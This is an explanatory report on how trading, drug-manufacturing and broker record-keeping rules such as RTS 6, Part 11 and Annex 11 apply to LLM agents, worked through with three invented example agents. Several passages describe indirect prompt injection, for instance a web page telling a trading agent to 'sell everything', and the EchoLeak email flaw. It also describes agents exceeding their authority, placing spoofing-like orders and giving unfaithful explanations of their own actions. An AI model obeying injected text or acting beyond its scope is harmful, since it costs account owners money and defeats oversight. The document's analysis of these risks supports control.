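# Applying kill-switch and record-keeping rules from regulated industries to AI agents

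## The three sets of rules and what an AI agent changes

For decades, regulated firms have let software act without a person approving each step. Trading programs send orders to exchanges in fractions of a second, drug plants keep manufacturing records in databases, and brokers store client correspondence on servers. Regulators responded with binding rules on how firms must limit these systems, stop them and record what they do. Some firms are now giving the same work to large language model (LLM) agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by calling software tools, with little or no human approval of each step.

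Most of the rules are older than LLM agents, but they still apply to them. A limit on orders covers an order no matter what produced it, and a duty to keep client letters covers a letter that a model wrote. The rules are hard to apply in practice because they were written for either a program that does the same thing every time or a human employee, and an LLM agent behaves like neither.

### Trading by algorithm

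A broker with "market access" can send orders straight to a stock exchange. By 2010 many US brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's own identifier. Some of those orders bypassed the broker's systems and nobody checked them before they reached the exchange, an arrangement the industry called "naked" access. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, gave the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cited 6 May 2010, when US prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, as an example of how fast markets can move, but it did not blame naked access for the fall.

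The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to apply pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can refuse an order before it reaches the market. The controls must stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must run the controls itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurance that it has its own. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC enforces the rule alongside FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the broker whose identifier is on the order is responsible for complying.

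The European Union arrived at similar rules through MiFID II, its 2014 law on financial markets. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) justifies the rules on the grounds that trading technology had changed a great deal in a decade and market participants now used it extensively. The published version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is usually called RTS 6. National regulators enforce it against investment firms that trade by algorithm. It covers the testing, staffing and approval of trading algorithms, as well as limits on orders. It also requires a kill switch, a means of halting a system's activity at once and cancelling what it has pending. The US broker Knight Capital had demonstrated the need for one in 2012, when its staff could not quickly halt a faulty trading program. The RTS 6 requirement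 applies specifically to orders, and the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately at every trading venue.

### Electronic records in drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, requires drug makers to keep extensive written records. In 1991 members of the industry met the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find out how they could replace paper records with electronic ones. The final rule took six years, and the FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) explains why the agency could not just reuse its rules for paper. A worker who corrects a paper record crosses out the old entry but leaves it legible, and a forger has trouble hiding a change, whereas someone who alters a database entry can destroy the original value without leaving a trace.

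The regulation, 21 CFR Part 11 (Part 11), therefore requires an audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted a record that also keeps the earlier values. It also requires validation, meaning documented evidence that a system does its intended job reliably, and each electronic signature must belong to one individual. Other laws and FDA regulations, such as those on GMP, determine which records a firm must keep. The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) calls these predicate rules. Part 11 applies to a required record once the firm keeps it electronically in place of paper. The FDA enforces both Part 11 and the predicate rules, largely through inspections.

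Europe's counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), a chapter of the EU's GMP guide that national inspectors apply. The Commission revised it that year because plants were using more, and more complex, computer systems. Its main principle is that replacing a manual operation with a computer system should not reduce product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. This principle applies to LLM agents more easily than most of the rules do because it compares the new system with the old process, whatever the technology. A further revision is under way. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on it but had yet to review them in detail.

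### Business records and evidence

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC power to prescribe which records brokers make and keep. Rule 17a-3 lists the records, including order tickets, trade confirmations and customer account ledgers, and Rule 17a-4 sets how and for how long brokers must store them. Brokers must keep many records, including communications about their business, for three years. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) describes these records as the primary means of monitoring whether brokers obey the securities laws, and notes that some brokers had recently deleted emails. For years brokers could store electronic records only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC (2022) now also allows a system with an audit trail from which the broker can recreate the original. The rules may change again, since Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda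 Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists possible changes to broker recordkeeping among the agency's plans.

Litigation creates a separate duty that applies in every industry. Under US common law, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, and judges enforce this with sanctions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (FRCP) sets the conditions for sanctions over lost electronic material. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court must find that the party should have kept the information, that it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and that further disclosure cannot restore or replace it. Firms comply with the duty by imposing a legal hold, which suspends normal deletion. The *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* rule out automatic deletion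 as an excuse if a firm let it continue in order to lose information.

A broker can read the SEC's list of required records in advance, but a legal hold covers any records relevant to the dispute, which can include logs of an agent's activity that no regulation required the firm to create.

### How an LLM agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, here called the host program, lets some of that text trigger actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and stresses that an agent need not have a separate part for each step. Many agents consist of one model that the host program runs repeatedly.

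Consider an invented trading agent that manages a $50,000 account at a broker. One run might go like this.

1. The owner types an instruction: keep about a fifth of the account in cash, and sell shares in any company that cuts its profit forecast.
2. The host program assembles a text for the model. It contains the firm's standing instructions, the owner's instruction, and a description of the available tools, such as reading the account, searching the news and placing an order.
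3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to outside software. Here it asks to read the account.
4. The host program carries out the request and adds the result to the text: $8,000 in cash and six holdings.
5. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and produces another tool call, a news search on the six companies. The search returns an article about a cut forecast.
6. The model produces an order to sell 60 shares of that company at $41 or better. The host program passes it to the broker's system, which accepts or rejects it.
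7. The result goes into the text, and the cycle continues until the model produces a closing message to the owner in place of a tool call.

The full record of all this, with the instructions, the material read, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, is the trace.

The model has no direct access to the account. Every action passes through the host program, so a firm can place a gate there. A gate is an automatic check, run by software outside the model, that can block any action, as a pre-trade control blocks an order. Much of what a firm can do to control an agent depends on actions passing through the host program.

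Other features of the design are less helpful. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually picks among the likely fragments partly at random. An agent is therefore not normally deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Each step also builds on the text so far, so if the model misreads the cash balance in step 4, every later order starts from the wrong figure. Qi and colleagues warn that small early errors can grow into serious actions in this way.

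The model also receives its instructions and its reading material in the same stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. A web page that the trading agent opens could contain the sentence "sell everything and buy this stock", and the model might act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It has affected commercial products. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

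### Two more example agents

Trading agents are the easiest AI agents to fit into existing rules, because their main output is an order and regulators have long written rules about orders. They also resemble products that brokers offer. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to explain its position on agentic trading at retail brokerages, including who is accountable for it.

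A second hypothetical agent drafts deviation reports at a drug plant. A deviation is a departure from procedure, such as a mixing step that ran ten minutes too long. The agent reads the batch record, the equipment logs and the operator's note, then writes an account of what happened and how serious it was. Quality staff use the report when deciding what to do with the batch.

The remaining example is a broker's AI agent that writes 200 client letters a day. It reads each client's file and recent messages, drafts a reply about fees, balances or a complaint, and sends it. No single letter moves much money, but each is a business communication that a client may rely on.

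### Four assumptions behind the rules

The rules don't state the four assumptions below, but their requirements imply them. These assumptions fit software better than people. A human clerk has off days, believes false emails and forgets why he did something, and regulators have dealt with that through training, supervision and asking him to explain. An LLM agent is a difficult case because it is software with some of the same faults, and those remedies suit it badly. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* makes the related point that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability on which ordinary supervision depends.

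The rules treat a system's behaviour as fixed until someone changes the system. RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before deployment and before any substantial update, and to record who made and who approved each material change. Annex 11 allows changes only under a defined procedure. This approach assumes that a test result holds as long as nothing has changed since the test. An agent's test result may not hold, because the same request can produce different actions on different days, a supplier can replace the model behind the service, and new material the agent reads can redirect a run without any change to the software.

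European drug regulators' draft Annex 22, on AI, allows only static models with deterministic output in critical GMP uses and excludes language models from them, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, which in November 2026 still described the text as a consultation draft. Freezing a model does not prevent every problem, though. The article, by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the client also used it at a packaging site. There it rated every event medium or low, including some that deserved a high rating, because it did not find familiar words such as "sterile". The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable, and the pattern appeared only when reviewers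 compared several months of results by site.

Most of the controls also depend on actions arriving in a known format. An order has a price, a quantity and a named security, so a short program can compare it with a limit, and this works equally well for the trading agent's orders. The letter agent's tool calls also have a format, with fields for recipient, subject and body, but the risk is in what the body says. A gate can count letters or check that an address belongs to a client, but it cannot reliably recognise a sentence that promises a return the broker never offered. The deviation agent can do harm by leaving out a temperature reading, which is even harder to catch. A firm can have a second language model read the text, but that check is no more deterministic than the agent.

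Under these rules, a named person is supposed to be responsible for each action. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order. Part 11 ties each signature to one individual, and Annex 11 calls for records of who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data. An agent typically works under an employee's login or its own account, and the employee may have given one general instruction that morning and seen none of the actions that followed. FINRA lists agents exceeding the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" among the main risks. Legal responsibility is fairly clear, at least for US orders, because the broker is responsible for everything under its identifier. But there is no longer an individual who chose the action and can account for it. Adding a reviewer would take a lot of time, since someone who spent three minutes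 on each of the 200 letters would need ten hours a day.

Finally, the rules assume that the recorded data explain the decision. An investigator who has an order ticket, the market data and a fixed program can rerun the program and see why it sold. For the invented run above, an ordinary audit trail would show the time and the sale of 60 shares at $41, but not the news article that led to it. The trace does include the article, so keeping traces helps a good deal. But a second run from the same trace may end differently, and any reasons the model wrote down are also model output and may not match what produced the order. Qi and colleagues warn that such unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust an agent too much.

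## Working out which rules apply and who is responsible

The trading, drug and record-keeping rules apply to activities and records, so a firm first has to work out whether its agent affects an order, writes to a record the firm must keep, or sends messages on the firm's behalf.

The rules for two of the three example agents are quick to identify. The deviation agent writes reports that GMP rules require, and if the plant keeps them electronically instead of on paper, Part 11 also applies. A plant in the EU would follow Annex 11, and the draft Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical uses. The letter agent sends business communications, which a US broker must supervise and keep. For both agents, which rules apply doesn't depend on how much of the text a person wrote.

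It is harder to work out which rules apply to the trading agent, at least in Europe. The US Market Access Rule covers a broker's orders however they were produced, but RTS 6 covers only firms that engage in algorithmic trading or give their clients direct access to trading venues. A firm whose staff approve every order might think it does neither.

### The European definition of algorithmic trading

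Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether and when to place an order, its price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them, or process completed trades.

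Trading can count as algorithmic under EU rules even if a trader clicks "approve" on each order. The definition covers trading with "limited or no human intervention", and a firm could argue that the click is a human intervention. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, rejected this argument in February 2026. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), approval does not change the fact that software determined part of the order, and trading falls outside the definition only if people determine every parameter. Trading is therefore still algorithmic if a trader picks the share, the price and the quantity, and software picks only the moment to send the order.

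Software that only informs a trader of an investment opportunity is outside the definition, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic. Suppose the example trading agent finds the article about a cut profit forecast and sends a trader a summary. RTS 6 does not apply if the trader then decides what to sell and enters the order by hand, but it does apply if the agent prepares the order for 60 shares at $41, even if a trader approves it.

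The case is harder when an agent messages the trader a recommendation to sell 60 shares at $41 or better, and the trader types in the order unchanged. The trader formally set every parameter, but the figures came from the software. ESMA lists machine-learning strategies among the activities that can count as determining parameters, including some that influence trading decisions without executing trades. A firm would therefore be unwise to assume that having a trader retype the order takes the agent out of scope.

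A language model probably counts as an algorithm under ESMA's description, a "computerised set of instructions or rules", because ESMA includes machine learning, even though nobody wrote down the rules that the model follows. ESMA's definition of a trading strategy is harder to apply. A strategy pursues a defined trading objective, and supervisors must be able to tell it apart from the firm's other strategies so that they can trace bad behaviour to its source. An LLM agent can switch from rebalancing a portfolio to trading on news with only a new instruction. ESMA warns firms against grouping everything into one strategy and also against claiming to have thousands. The simplest solution is probably to give each agent a single trading objective and a fixed list of securities and venues.

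The briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in authorisations and inspections. The main requirements that a firm avoids by not trading algorithmically are the detailed ones in RTS 6. ESMA still expects such a firm to have controls against mistaken orders, such as price limits and maximum order sizes, because MiFID II imposes general duties of sound organisation on every investment firm.

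### When the model comes from a supplier

A firm that deploys an LLM agent will usually rent the model from another company, but under ESMA's reading the firm still answers to the regulator. An investment firm that uses a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. It must understand and control the algorithm's design, testing and operation. Its contract should give it access to data, test documents and records, and it must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help.

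Suspension is the easier requirement to meet, since the firm can stop its own host program from passing on orders. Understanding the design is harder, because the developer trained the model and the firm may know little about how. Where a firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows it to rely on a contract in which the supplier commits to compliance, though the firm remains responsible if the supplier fails to comply. That arrangement suits companies that sell trading software, but a company that sells a general-purpose model to many kinds of customers may have little reason to promise that it complies with RTS 6. The firm then has to rely on its own tests and on gates around the model.

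When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. If both firms trade algorithmically, both are responsible. If the algorithm comes from a non-EU company that isn't authorised in the EU as an investment firm, only the EU firm is responsible.

MiFID II goes further for direct electronic access, where a member of a trading venue lets a client send orders there electronically through its membership. The provider must ensure that its clients comply with MiFID II and the venue's rules. It is solely responsible for that compliance unless the client is also an authorised investment firm, in which case both are responsible. So a bank providing this access could be responsible for orders from an LLM agent that it did not choose and whose workings it cannot see. The bank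 must vet the client beforehand and run its own pre-trade controls, separate from the client's, with settings that only the bank can change.

### Customers who bring their own agents

In the US, retail brokers have let customers connect agents without accepting responsibility for what the agents decide. Robinhood (2026) launched its service on 27 May. A customer connects an outside agent, such as one built on Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents use other companies' software. The agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. The customer receives a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

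According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it can't trade in. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Public began offering similar agents in March 2026 and SoFi did in June. Robinhood started with shares only, but Finder says it has since added options and crypto.

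Robinhood's terms put the responsibility on the customer. The company states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. The customer must also review the account and make sure that the agent is working as intended, although Robinhood warns in the same terms that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

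Robinhood originally let customers tell an agent to trade without asking them first, and said only that agents would show orders in advance "when appropriate". Its later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that approvals are on by default. This gives customers a chance to catch mistakes, but in the EU the activity would still be algorithmic trading. The page also offers agents inside Robinhood's own app, ready to scan the market and trade, and repeats the disclaimer about third-party agents. That disclaimer is harder to defend when the broker supplies the agent's tools and the screen where the customer sets it up.

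A contract like this can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot remove a broker's regulatory duties. The Market Access Rule still binds whichever broker sends the orders to an exchange. Duties that concern the decision to trade are less certain to apply. For example, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If an outside agent picks the trade, it isn't clear that the broker has recommended anything.

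The question of which rules apply and who is responsible was central to a letter that seven House Democrats sent to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). The letter contains 13 questions. The members asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent alters, limits or removes the broker's duties, including those on best interest, supervision and record-keeping. They asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability the developer bears. Other questions covered safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals and transaction logs. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on false information or prompt injection, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

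In their letter, the members encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in a rule it proposed in 2023 and withdrew in 2025. The proposal covered conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The members asked for written answers by 31 July, but the SEC had published no reply by mid-August.

### FINRA's position on agents

*GenAI*, the chapter on generative AI in FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules "are intended to be technologically neutral" and continue to apply when firms use AI. It names supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing as areas that AI can affect. For instance, Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business, and a firm that relies on AI within that system may need to consider how accurate and reliable the model is.

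Besides agents exceeding their authority, the chapter lists these risks:

- Agents may act without a person checking or approving what they do.
- Reasoning that runs over many steps can make results difficult to trace or explain.
- Agents that work with sensitive data may store, disclose or misuse it.
- General-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge that a task requires.
- A badly designed reward function, the measure of success that guides an agent's training, may lead it to decisions that harm investors, firms or markets.

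Agents also share the faults of other generative AI, such as stating false information as fact. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and deciding where a person should review an agent's work.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report in December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA again singles out agents, which can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. It suggests practices such as narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

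A broker that followed this last suggestion could not run the example trading agent. Yet FINRA has itself observed that firms are exploring agents that execute trades, and Robinhood's customers already use them. A firm can depart from these suggested practices, but it would be sensible to record its reasons and the controls it uses instead.

### Gaps in the newer rules

For trading, laws and guidance about AI itself mostly don't fill the gaps in the older rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones and requires disclosure for certain others. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, so the Act's heavier duties, such as automatic logging, do not apply to it. The list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. Disclosure duties may apply where an AI system deals directly with people,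 so they are more likely to affect an agent that writes to clients in the EU than one that trades.

That leaves MiFID II and RTS 6, neither of which specifically addresses AI. ESMA recommends that national regulators examine AI through two existing duties: the firm's annual assessment of its own trading systems, and the requirement that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. From the second duty, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA does not say how much explanation is enough, and a firm cannot fully explain why an LLM agent's model chose one order over another, although it can explain its host program, its limits and the instructions it gave the agent.

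US bank regulators left a more deliberate gap by excluding AI agents from their new guidance on the quantitative models that banks use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace their 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In the meantime, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

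The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit language models and was slowing banks down. It criticizes the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it, even though examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents.

The OCC (2026) partly addressed this complaint in November with a framework for its examiners that covers agents, which it calls "agentic SI" (it now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI). The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents, so the example trading agent needs tighter control than many more sophisticated systems. But as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory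 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, the framework sets no enforceable standards and no expectations for banks. A bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions but can't be sure which answers will satisfy the examiner.

State regulators have done something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Some state officials want binding law. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September 2026 to set up a comprehensive framework for regulating AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

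### Whether the existing rules are enough

ESMA's briefing is the best evidence that existing rules are adequate. ESMA applied a definition from a 2014 law to trading that uses machine learning, without changing its wording, and got clear answers about what the law covers and who is responsible. Rules about a particular technology also date quickly, and the OCC already expects to update its new framework regularly. Acting too soon can also do harm. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* warns that an SEC that is too slow, too rigid or too inclined to treat novelty as suspect can stifle innovation with costs and uncertainty.

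The case against relies on situations where the older rules assume a human actor and there isn't one. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, give the example of spoofing in US commodity and derivatives markets, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. An agent might place and cancel orders in that pattern without being told to by its user or developer. The orders could mislead other traders as much as deliberate spoofing would, but perhaps nobody would have the intent that the law requires. The US derivatives regulator has held firms responsible for conventional trading algorithms. Its staff reminded firms in 2024 that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how the intent requirement would work.

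The same lawyers think it is unsettled whether an agent that picks trades for a retail customer is legally giving "investment advice". If it is, the adviser might be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool to customers. They think the SEC may end up deciding this case by case through enforcement, and they compare this to crypto, where similar questions led to years of litigation. The House Democrats added that agents trained on similar data may make the same trades at the same time even if each broker's controls work properly, a problem that no single firm can solve.

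Existing rules work well when a regulated firm chooses and runs the agent. The firm is responsible for the orders, records or letters even if a supplier is involved, and it has no good reason to wait for new law before putting controls in place. Its difficulty is how to comply, particularly where a rule requires an explanation. The rules work much less well when a retail customer brings the agent. The broker has disclaimed responsibility for it, the developer may not be regulated as a financial firm, and responsibility falls on the customer, whom the rules exist to protect. The SEC could settle much of this by saying which of the broker's duties still apply. The problem of intent is separate because it can arise even when a firm runs its own agent, and resolving it may take legislation or a court ruling.

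| Agent | Rules that apply | Who is responsible | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | US: Market Access Rule, FINRA's supervision rule, SEC record-keeping rules. EU: MiFID II and RTS 6, even if a trader approves each order. | The broker or investment firm that runs it. In the EU, also any provider of direct electronic access. | Who answers for the agent's decisions if a customer connects it; whether its developer must register; how rules that require intent apply. |
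| Deviation agent | GMP rules. US: also Part 11, if the electronic report replaces paper. EU: also Annex 11. | The drug maker, even if a supplier provides the model. | Whether this would be a critical use under the draft Annex 22; whether the agent's drafts and trace form part of the required record. |
| Letter agent | SEC Rule 17a-4; FINRA's rules on supervision, communications and fair dealing. | The broker, even if no employee read the letter. | How much review of 200 letters a day counts as reasonable supervision; whether the broker must keep prompts and drafts as well as letters. |

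## Testing an agent before use and after each change

Drug and trading rules both require a firm to test a system before relying on it and again after important changes. No SEC or FINRA rule requires comparable testing for software that writes client letters, so a broker would have to justify its testing of the letter agent under FINRA's general duty to supervise. In each case the firm uses a limited number of tests to predict how the system will behave later, and those predictions are much less reliable for an LLM agent than for a fixed program.

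### What the existing rules require

Section 11.10(a) of Part 11 requires firms to validate systems for accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance, and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. It doesn't specify a method or a pass mark. In its 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing this requirement and advised firms to base the amount of validation on a documented risk assessment. It gave a word processor used only to write procedures as an example of software where validation matters little. The deviation agent differs from a word processor because it chooses the wording of the documents it produces.

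The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) develops the same approach. It is written for medical device makers, so a drug plant can borrow the method but can't treat it as the rule for its own systems. The firm first defines what the software is for, then works out whether a failure could foreseeably endanger patients. If so, the firm tests more rigorously, for example with written scripts and expected results. Otherwise, an experienced tester can try to make the software fail and keep a shorter record. Scripts are awkward for an LLM agent because a good deviation report can take many forms, so the expected result has to be a list of facts that the report must include, such as the temperature reading and the length of the overrun.

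Annex 11 requires European plants to justify their acceptance criteria on the basis of risk and to show that their test scenarios were suitable, particularly for data limits and error handling. Plants must also re-evaluate their systems periodically. The proposed revision would apply risk management throughout a system's life and tighten oversight of suppliers, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

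RTS 6 requires a firm to check before deployment that its algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these checks in an environment separate from live trading, and must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with each venue's systems. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. The first live use must be cautious, with preset limits on the number of securities and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and positions. The example trading agent might start with two heavily traded shares, one venue and a maximum order value of $500.

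The firm must also validate its algorithms every year and issue a report. ESMA (2026) expects this self-assessment to state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6. The risk management function has primary responsibility for it, and senior management must approve it.

RTS 6 also requires a stress test at twice the firm's highest volume of messages, and twice its highest volume of trades, from the previous six months. If its agents peaked at 40 orders a minute, its systems must cope with 80. ESMA recognises that trades are harder to simulate than messages, because the test has to run from the creation of an order to the processing of the completed trade, and it expects only a reasonable level of assurance from the trade test. Unlike older trading systems, an agent relies on a rented model, which may respond slowly or reject requests when it is busy. A firm can test its own gates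 cheaply by feeding them stored tool calls at double speed. It should also send double the usual traffic to the model, since an agent that waits 40 seconds for a response may trade on an old price.

### Draft Annex 22

European inspectors drafted *Annex 22* with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates from many countries. The draft covers models that learned their function from data and have critical uses, meaning uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static (they do not adapt during use) and deterministic, so the draft excludes language models from critical uses. Firms may use language models for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

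For the models it permits, the draft sets out a demanding test:

- The firm describes the intended use and all common and rare variations in the input, divided into subgroups such as site, equipment or type of defect.
- An expert in the process sets the pass marks before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces.
- The test data cover every subgroup, in large enough numbers for adequate statistical confidence. Nobody may have used them to develop the model.
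- The system records which features of the input contributed to each result and, where applicable, the model's confidence. If confidence is very low, the firm should consider having the model return "undecided".
- After release, the firm controls changes, monitors performance and checks that new inputs still resemble those it tested.

Testing by subgroup would probably have revealed that a classifier was rating every deviation at a packaging site medium or low. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the classifier's owner now requires a formal change and an assessment before using it at any site missing from its training data.

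The draft also lets a firm test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The firm must then define the reviewer's responsibility, monitor the reviewer's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. It may have to check every output. These clauses apply to critical uses, so adding a reviewer does not by itself make a use non-critical. This is a problem for the deviation agent because staff use its reports to decide what to do with a batch. A plant could plausibly argue that an agent is non-critical if it only finds and summarises similar past deviations, but would struggle to argue this if the agent judges how serious a new deviation is.

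### Objections to the exclusion

ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wants regulators to allow language models in critical uses if a firm has evaluated them rigorously and justified their use on the basis of risk. It argues that dividing uses into critical and non-critical ignores degrees of risk, and that the draft never explains what makes an impact "direct". Cautious firms may therefore treat too many uses as critical. ISPE also points out that common measures of a classifier's accuracy do not suit generated text, and proposes others, such as relevance and logical consistency. Many respondents shared its opposition to a categorical ban on named technologies. GMP Publishing describes this opposition as one of the most significant themes of the consultation, and *LFF’s Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish life-sciences consortium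 LifeFactFuture, calls for case-by-case evaluation instead.

Removing the exclusion would not by itself make the draft workable for language models. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) explains why several of the draft's other controls fit them badly. A plant cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data when someone else trained the model on much of the web. The model's explanations of its own results may be unfaithful, so they can't replace the record of contributing features that the draft requires. The probability that a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so a threshold for marking results "undecided" may let confident errors through. The rule that a model must perform as well as the process it replaces is also hard to apply, because most organisations have never measured their staff's error rate.

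These are stronger reasons for caution than the lack of determinism. A deterministic model always gives the same result for the same case, which makes faults easier to reproduce and investigate. But a plant hardly ever has exactly the same deviation twice. Its staff need to know how often the model is wrong about new cases, and they can't infer that from its determinism.

Drapeau proposes testing the reviewer and the model together. A plant would approve one person to use one version of a system for one task, and would reassess the approval if any of these changed. The test would include planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, which the reviewer would have to find under realistic time pressure. This is a practical way to meet the draft's requirement for consistent reviewers, and a plant could adopt it whatever the final text allows.

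The FDA has not proposed a similar ban. Its draft guidance of January 2025 describes a seven-step assessment of whether an AI model is credible for a defined use, according to Drapeau. But the FDA does expect companies to review what AI produces. In April 2026 it sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate section on AI, because the manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

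### Whether the ban will survive

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, is now reconsidering the exclusion. By February 2026 it had received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and industry groups had asked it to allow language models in critical uses under a risk-based framework, according to its meeting notes (EMA, 2026). In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' group, told O'Connell that the drafters would decide whether to judge models by their effect on quality and patients and by how well firms can reduce the risks, rather than by whether they are deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

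EMA held an expert workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, including how reliably guardrails can catch invented data and how a firm can keep them validated when the underlying model changes. EMA also asked whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe to delegate under every combination of guardrails and human oversight. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics. These associations had mostly asked for looser rules, so the open session was not a neutral sample of expert opinion.

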